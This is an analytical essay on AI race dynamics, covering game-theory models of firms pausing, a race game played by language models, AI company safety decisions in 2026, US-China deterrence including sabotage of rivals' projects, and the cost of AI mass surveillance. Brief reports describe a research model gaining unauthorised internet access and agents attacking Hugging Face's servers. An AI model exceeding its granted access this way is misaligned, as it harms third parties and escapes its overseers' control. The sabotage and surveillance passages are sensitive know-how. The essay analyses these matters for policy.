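Secrecy makes restraint harder because AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm can race for some time before its rival finds out. Between the two cutoffs, pacing is sustainable only if this delay is short enough. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the firms, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

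### When a firm cannot see whether its rival has stopped

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms advance at full speed until they stop for good. Only advancing creates danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped.

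If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the hazard rate equals the rate at which further progress raises a firm's profits. A firm left alone at that point has no reason to continue, so whichever firm stops first knows that the other will follow.

Suppose instead that news that a rival has stopped arrives late. In one of the paper's examples, if time is measured in years, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 25%. The discount rate is 10% and the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, so late news alone is not much of an obstacle to stopping when the danger is this extreme.

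Distrust is a bigger reason, because each firm may suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* imply that neither firm stops if each puts the chance of a rational rival below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms might stop immediately or never. Above 17%, they will probably stop, and if each puts the chance at 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%. When racing is less dangerous, firms need more trust to stop. At a hazard rate of 0.6, both race to certain disaster unless each puts the chance of a rational rival above about 38%.

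As monitoring improves, firms can become less likely to stop before they become more likely to. When news travels fast, a firm has more reason to stop first, since its rival will soon follow, but it also loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. In the original example, if each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, they can agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. Between seven months and 2.3 years, the agreement fails because both prefer to wait for proof. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information could be harmful, but in their model this is because it reveals how close the race is.

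Fudenberg and Koh also consider a state risk, which would remain after everyone stopped. A greater danger can prolong this race, because firms that will probably be destroyed anyway have little future profit to protect. Suppose another year of development permanently adds 0.1 to the hazard rate, and the discount rate is 10%. If the hazard rate is already 0.1, a firm stops unless another year of progress would raise its profits by more than 50%. If the hazard rate is already 0.9, a gain of just over 10% is enough for the firm to continue. So a higher hazard gives a firm more reason to slow down only if slowing down makes it safer.

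### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the incentive to race into parts. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third when all three are level.

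Delay is useful in this model because it gives safety research more time. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab accepts it. If one rule slowed every lab equally, the only cost to them would be a month's discounting, so a reduction of 0.25% (0.0025 in cumulative hazard) would be enough. A lab in a race requires

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of industry value. With three labs this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of it. Another 0.50 points arise because a lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

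| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay limited to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
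| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend exactly half their computing power on capability, and the 7.5 points are the amount needed to produce that split. The calculation does show that discounting and the shared hazard, which together account for only 0.75%, can't explain why labs would race that hard if they knew the danger was that great.

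Labs might also race because they think the danger is much smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a racing lab requires that chance to fall by only 1.7% per month of delay. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though Gan points out that an estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate.

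The share of the extra risk attributed to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the labs already count all the hazard they create closes only the remaining 39%. The average of the two is 65%, or 44% in the less dangerous version. Each problem makes the other worse, because a lab that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed.

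If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace by itself, the other two cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same rule achieves when it binds all three. Labs would also slow to the common rule's pace if all of them published every capability finding immediately, since none could then get ahead. But actual open releases come late and leave out private research, and foreign rivals can use them too.

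### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they follow the company's intentions, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, though it leaves open that the steps might later become law.

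Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits might lead labs to put more work into safety. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research to 75%, leaving no computing power to serve customers. If they put the same effort into safety but also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

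That conclusion is probably too pessimistic, because in Gan's model each lab chooses one fixed pace and cannot react to what it learns about the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, an auditor who told rivals about a firm's unreleased models would make mutual restraint easier to sustain. The accord does not yet give rivals this information, because it doesn't require companies to publish audit results, but it does create the auditors and regular meetings needed to share it. The meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since they bring competitors together to set standards.

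### Testing the temptation to race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a simplified AI race in pairs. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and compared the results.

In every round, both players secretly choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a player forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. Safe earns 1 point against a safe player and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while Unsafe earns 2.4 against a safe player and 2 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front then wins 100 points, or the two split them if they are level. But the winner may lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 depending on the version of the game.

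Suppose Ann chooses Safe in the first round and Bob chooses Unsafe. Ann earns 0.6 points and moves to 1, while Bob earns 2.4 and moves to 1.5. If both then choose Safe until the race ends after round five, Ann finishes with 4.6 points. Bob finishes half a step ahead and wins the prize, which brings his total to 106.4. Because he chose Unsafe in one round out of five, he has an 18% chance of losing all his points in the riskiest version, so his expected score is 87.2. The table gives the expected scores for each pair of first-round choices, with Safe in all four later rounds.

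| First round | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Ann Safe, Bob Unsafe | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| Both Unsafe | 45.9 | 45.9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Herd describes. If both players choose Unsafe, each scores 9 points less than if both had chosen Safe. In the full game, Ann can respond to Bob's move in the second round, so the temptation to choose Unsafe is weaker than this table suggests.

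People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. A standard model of how strategies spread in a population predicts that Unsafe choices should fall from 98% to 2% when the risk factor rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the versions of the game with those two risk factors. People responded mainly to the other player's last move, and they took more risks when they were behind. This is evidence against the idea that a higher risk reliably makes competitors cautious. However, the setback in this game hits only the winner, so the experiment measures how tempted people are to go fast but not how willing they are to endanger others.

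The seven language models varied widely in how often they chose Unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and its GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. These rates may not reflect attitudes to risk. Pham and colleagues tested how well an eighth model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. These results don't show how a company that uses AI advisers would behave.

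### What AI companies have done

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned about both companies. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger well but are "locked in a race to get there first", and that they believe no rival would be as responsible as they are (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, responded in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

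This supports the models' assumptions that firms can race while fully aware of the danger and that distrust of rivals drives them. It is weaker evidence that racing has already made Anthropic careless. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected it to cut corners under the pressure. He had worked there for only four months. He left two months before he would have received any shares, which suggests that he is sincere but doesn't make his prediction more accurate.

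Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, asked an audience how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop more safely. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, about 100 people were present, and roughly 40% of them worked at leading AI companies. They typically answered that the company would be three months ahead and would give up a third of that lead.

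A show of hands in one room is weak evidence, and these people were predicting what a company would do. Still, their answer fits a race in which firms value both safety and their lead. In Gan's main scenario, a month's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point if one of the three labs waits, and by about two points if all three do. Gan's scenario takes its figures from Kokotajlo's own group, so the two don't corroborate each other.

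OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to explain as a simple race. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). By its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's alignment standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

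In a pure race no firm slows down alone, so these decisions are evidence against the bleakest models. OpenAI may now consider the danger so great that a short pause is worthwhile even if nobody follows, as is the case when the danger exceeds Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff. More likely, OpenAI slowed down because the accidents threatened it in particular. The formal models include only a disaster that ruins every firm, but a company whose agents break into another company's servers can expect lawsuits and lost customers that its rivals escape. It therefore has a private reason to prevent accidents that people can trace to it, but a much weaker one to reduce a danger that all the firms share.

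The pauses were also short and partial. Nolan reports that on 28 August, ten days after announcing the first pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a product, but a company can withhold one model while it trains the next. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. The financial rewards for staying ahead were large throughout, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations that could exceed $1 trillion.

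Fudenberg and Koh's treatment of secrecy is flawed because it assumes that a model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased research model. Rivals may therefore face danger from a model before they know it exists, and restraint that covers only public releases would not address that danger.

Another assumption is that safety research gains from extra time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and Gan also assumes that more capable AI doesn't speed it up. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic hope that more capable AI will speed up safety research. If they are right, slowing capability research would slow safety research too, and a pause would achieve less than these models imply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares this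 hope but still favours voluntary steps to slow down, along with binding rules for all companies.

Some people in the industry support a joint slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Such statements may make each firm more confident that its rivals would stop if it did, but the firm still can't check. Coxon told Axios that fear of China, as well as of OpenAI, helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead, and an agreement among American companies would not remove the fear of China.

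## Rivalry between states and the danger of war

A government can order its own AI companies to slow down, but no one can order two rival governments to do the same. Each has to look after its own safety, and the steps it takes can make the other less safe, a problem political scientists call a security dilemma. Suppose the United States builds an AI system that finds flaws in the software of its power grid so that engineers can repair them. The same system could find flaws in China's grid. Chinese officials can't verify that the Americans only want to repair their own, so they build a similar system and prepare to use it, which creates a new threat to the United States.

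*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI may worsen this dilemma because rivals can't easily measure each other's AI capabilities, a lead may grow very quickly, and automated warfare leaves less time to decide in a crisis.

### Uncertain strength and short warning

A state can use satellite photographs to find a rival's missile silos and bombers, but not to judge how good its AI models are. Large data centres are visible, but the same building can be used to run a chatbot or to design weapons, and developers' tests of their models are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore disagree about which of them is stronger. If each thinks it would probably win a war, neither has much reason to back down. Secret cyberattacks add to the danger, because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its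 opponent has already broken into its systems.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks cyberattacks could also make war slightly less likely if both sides are about equally good at them. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that commanders who can't tell whether an enemy is inside their systems will have less confidence in any complex operation, so they will be slower to start one. But he also argues that if only one side could clear its own systems of intruders and disable its enemy's, its conventional forces could become much more powerful, at least for a while. Even between equals, commanders will hesitate only if they suspect an intrusion, so the risk is highest when an intrusion is both serious and well hidden.

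The fear of a fast-growing lead comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and build better systems, which then do the research faster. A state a few months ahead when this begins might soon be far ahead. Its rivals may worry that AI will let it find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down every missile they fire. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unfounded worries of this kind can make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

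Automation also shortens crises. If one side's AI can plan an attack in minutes, the other side has to be able to respond in minutes. A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons might therefore let a computer decide when to launch them, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

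AI advice could make leaders calmer and better informed, but it could also mislead them. The strategist Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that an AI which assumed that all leaders act rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy might also manipulate the AI. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, scores of academic and think-tank projects, including one at King's College London, have studied how inclined AI is towards nuclear war. While humans control AI, the most useful experiment would compare leaders who have AI advice with leaders who don't. A simulation in which models command both sides tests the models' judgement, but it can't show whether a president would follow their advice.

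### Attacking before it is too late

A state that expects a rival to overtake it permanently may prefer to attack while it still can. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, considers this the most relevant way an AI race could lead to war. He adds that how close a breakthrough actually is matters less than how close leaders believe it is.

Suppose a trailing state values the present balance of power at 100 and domination by its rival at 0. It can attack the rival's data centres. If the fighting stays limited, the attack stops the rival's project and preserves the balance at a cost of 10, for a payoff of 90. If the attack starts a major war, the payoff is −400. Let w be the chance of a major war, and let q be the chance that the rival will gain lasting dominance if nobody stops it. Then

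value of waiting = 100 × (1 − q)

value of attacking = 90 × (1 − w) − 400 × w.

| Chance that the attack starts a major war | Value of attacking | The state attacks if it puts the chance of domination above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65.5 | 34.5% |
| 10% | 41 | 59% |
| 15% | 16.5 | 83.5% |
| 20% | −8 | never |

The case for attacking also depends on how likely the attack is to succeed. Suppose the chance of a major war is 10%, but a limited attack stops the project only half the time and otherwise leaves the chance of domination unchanged. The state is then better off waiting, even if it is certain that its rival will dominate it.

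A settlement could leave both sides better off. With a 10% chance of war, the trailing state would accept any guaranteed arrangement worth more than 41 to it, and the leader would avoid an attack. But the leader would have to keep its promise after it had become strong enough to break it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had such an advantage. One possibility he mentions is building AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to replace these models with ones lacking this safeguard. He doubts that the United States would constrain itself that much.

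States have seriously considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the usually pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to prevent its rise. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that such strikes are rare even when they make strategic sense, and that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

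Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States or China would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Many leaders may still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

Taiwan makes this rivalry more dangerous, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. An AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war. Delaney adds that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on American data centres would seem less outlandish.

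### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the temptation to attack to create stability. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would make it known that they will sabotage any project that threatens to give one country dominance or to escape human control. If everyone expects this, nobody has much to gain from starting such a project. They think the AI powers are already roughly in this position.

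The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its data or code so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply with malware, and after that it could fire missiles at the data centres. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect a large project by burying it, since construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

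To keep a dispute from spreading, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes building data centres far from cities and having governments agree on which AI projects count as threats. Inspectors, perhaps AI systems that report only whether a site complies, would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. The paper recommends these measures instead of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission recommended in 2024. It argues that China would see the site from space and would not wait for the project to finish.

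The closest precedent is a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption behind it, that outsiders can detect dangerous progress at some stage and stop it there.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether states could deter each other from seeking dominance in AI by threatening sabotage. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a leading state can advance in steps too small to justify a war. Its rivals may not know what it has achieved. If they do attack, it can rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. The attacker also risks retaliation. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently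 damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of being dominated to the risk of such a response.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics judge sabotage by the standards of retaliation. Sabotage stops the project itself, so it can deter even if the victim doesn't know who did it. They propose fully automated AI research as a line that states should not cross, and say that in most projections such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. The United States has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

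Their point about attribution is only partly convincing. An anonymous saboteur can delay a project, but its owner can't negotiate with an opponent it can't identify. An objection from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND is harder to answer. A state that gives in to the threat loses its project, which is also what happens if it carries on and its rivals sabotage it. Suppose the project is worth 100 and sabotage has an 80% chance of ending it. Carrying on is then worth 20 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. To deter the state, rivals therefore have to go beyond sabotage and threaten a loss greater than the project itself, or offer something in return for restraint.

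Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its project, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting it and would reveal its intentions by doing so. This could give its rivals more time, but it could also convince them that they need to attack.

MAIM also conflicts with the effort to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM have a reason to oppose the strictest computer security at AI companies, because rivals need to be able to watch and disrupt their work. Weaknesses that let Chinese intelligence into an American laboratory could also let in criminals. In the Perry World House volume, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage instead calls for a shared minimum of strong security for the most capable projects.

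Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He then estimates a 60% chance that, if so, China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how MAIM can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely.

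### The "Suicide Region"

MAIM relies on states being afraid of what a race might bring. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a model in which this fear has no effect. Two states can each deploy AGI. Deployment costs the first state I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces value V, of which the other state gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. Their payoffs are

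first to deploy = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same whether or not a state is first, so it cancels when the state compares the two outcomes. Being first is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

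Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs the first state 10, a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each state, and the second state gains nothing from the AI. The suicide region then covers AI values from 12.5 to 37.5. If the AI is worth 20, the first state expects −14 and the second −20, so each wants to be first. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 instead, they expect −194 and −200. Being first is still better by 6, and the region now extends to 262.5.

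When states distrust each other, fear of a catastrophe can give them another reason to race. Suppose each state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70% chance. Each then believes that deploying before its rival lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, this belief adds 10 units to the advantage of being first, enough to make a state deploy an AI that is worth nothing to it. If the harm would be 1,000 units, it adds 100. Tan calls this addition the saviour premium.

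Nuclear deterrence works differently from Tan's model because a state can avoid disaster by holding its fire. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In Tan's model, a state that holds back gains no protection because its rival deploys anyway.

The result depends mostly on that assumption. In the example, both states would get 0 if neither deployed, which is better than −14 or −20, so a state that knew its rival would hold back would hold back too. Tan mentions a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan explains that the results differ because the states in the RAND model choose before a race begins, while those in the suicide region are already racing. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race from the start, and they can still stop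 if each is confident enough that the other will follow. The suicide region is therefore best understood as describing what happens when rivals lack that confidence.

Sharing the benefits would remove the region altogether. With the numbers above, Tan's formulas imply that the second state would need 40% of the benefits if the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and about 49% if it is 1,000. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AI pay for the damage. This might restrain a company, but no court can force a nuclear power to pay.

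### How much a lead is worth

Tan's model and the case for preventive attack both assume that the loser of an AI race loses nearly everything. Fearon disputes this for countries with nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a country's ability to defend itself usually depended on the relative size of its economy and army. Nuclear weapons ended that dependence. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and 7% as many as the United States, yet neither can safely invade it. A war between nuclear-armed states is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk, so a weak state that cares enough about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

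To defeat nuclear deterrence, AI would have to let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop nearly every weapon the rival sent. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks and choose routes at random. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or hide them offshore.

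Superintelligence might find ways to disarm a nuclear power that no human strategist has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare human speculation about whether it could do so to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon objects that anyone who assumes AI could do anything imaginable can no longer compare policies, because no precaution would be enough. His objection is more persuasive for the systems of the next few years, which will still depend on factories, sensors and soldiers, than for superintelligence.

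If Fearon is right, falling behind is much less harmful than the earlier examples assume. Suppose it leaves the trailing state with 60 instead of 0. Waiting is then worth at least 60, so the state never attacks when the chance of a major war is 10%. When the chance is 5%, it attacks only if it is more than 86% sure that it will fall behind for good.

Fearon accepts that AI could disturb the nuclear balance. A state that fears its nuclear weapons are vulnerable will build more of them or put them on higher alert, which is expensive and makes accidents more likely. AI might also help a state seize territory that its opponent doesn't consider worth a nuclear war. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

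A lead may also be short because rivals can steal the leader's model. A trained model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely copy an American one if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI does the research. Delaney adds that a thief still needs computing power to run what it steals, and Chinese companies have far less of it than American ones. China could therefore run far fewer copies of a stolen model, so theft would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

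### Whether China is racing

American politicians and executives often describe the United States and China as in a race. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Neither country has imposed the secrecy or the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Rendall and colleagues quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a Chinese effort is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of these actors are technology companies, which have a financial interest in light regulation.

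The behaviour of both countries gives this view some support. Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, which makes little sense if they want an exclusive lead. The United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. But a secret Chinese project would leave few public traces, and a country with so little computing power might publish its models because it is behind. The evidence makes an all-out Chinese race unlikely at present, but it doesn't show what China would do if it had the chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

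### What the rivals have agreed

No state benefits if its rival loses control of a powerful AI system, so even enemies share an interest in preventing it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states could share methods for keeping AI under control in the same way. This requires little trust, because the state that shares a method gains when its rival is safer.

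If states agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the others were complying. Brundage suggests that inspectors could start with chips, which can be tracked because they are hard to make. Each country would show what most of its computing power was being used for, leaving too little unexplained to matter. He cautions that outside observation probably won't reveal whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. Past arms control agreements took years of negotiation and research, so he wants governments to begin before a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis.

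In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*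 (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, the two governments can later disagree about what "involved" means, such as whether an officer must approve every strike or only switch the system on.

Britain wants a broader agreement, and on 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks would matter most between the United States and China, both G20 members, because neither can otherwise tell whether the other keeps people in charge of its weapons.

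## Mass surveillance

Many governments already use AI to watch their own populations. Mass surveillance means collecting and examining information about all or a large part of a population without a prior reason to suspect anyone in particular. Targeted surveillance starts with a suspect, as when a witness sees a man buying explosives and the police get a warrant to read his messages. If the police instead search everybody's messages for talk of explosives, that is mass surveillance, even if they arrest only him.

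Mass surveillance requires someone to examine the data collected, whether immediately or later, and for years governments collected far more than they could examine. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that the US National Security Agency (NSA) spent billions trying to "collect it all". After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the collection, all the agency could show Congress was that it had helped to catch a single $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. London has cameras everywhere, but hardly anyone watches the recordings. Ball argues that AI removes this limit because software can now read and watch what is collected.

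### The cost of reading everything

If a government recorded everything that one million people say and write, at 20,000 words per person per day, it would collect 20 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the government would need about 167,000 full-time readers, or one for every six people it watches. For a language model, the same text is about 27 billion tokens, at about three-quarters of a word per token. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading it would cost about $2,700 a day, or roughly a dollar per person per year.

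The assumed price of ten cents suits a small model, and stronger models cost much more. At $5 per million tokens, the bill would be about $133,000 a day. Even then, human readers would cost far more. If each reader earned only $50 a day, their wages would total $8.3 million a day, and a model would be cheaper at any price below about $310 per million tokens.

A rich state could afford to monitor its whole population with AI. At ten cents per million tokens, reading 20,000 words a day from each of about 340 million Americans would cost about $330 million a year. By comparison, two American immigration agencies awarded $513 million to 11 surveillance companies in 2026, according to a study by advocacy groups described in Truthout's *New Report Highlights Growing Partnership Between Surveillance Tech and ICE* (2026).

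The example leaves out the cost of collecting what people say and write. Most conversations take place out of range of any microphone the government controls, many messaging apps encrypt what people write, and speech has to be transcribed. Giving the model context adds to the cost, but a remark often makes sense only beside earlier ones. If the model rereads each person's last 30 days every night, the daily cost rises from $2,700 to about $80,000. The example also assumes that the government knows who wrote each message, and it doesn't include the work of deciding whom to investigate.

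### From collection to arrest

A surveillance system has to collect records, link them to people, interpret them, flag the ones that matter and act on the result. Press reports and the inventory of AI uses published by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) show how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, carries out each step.

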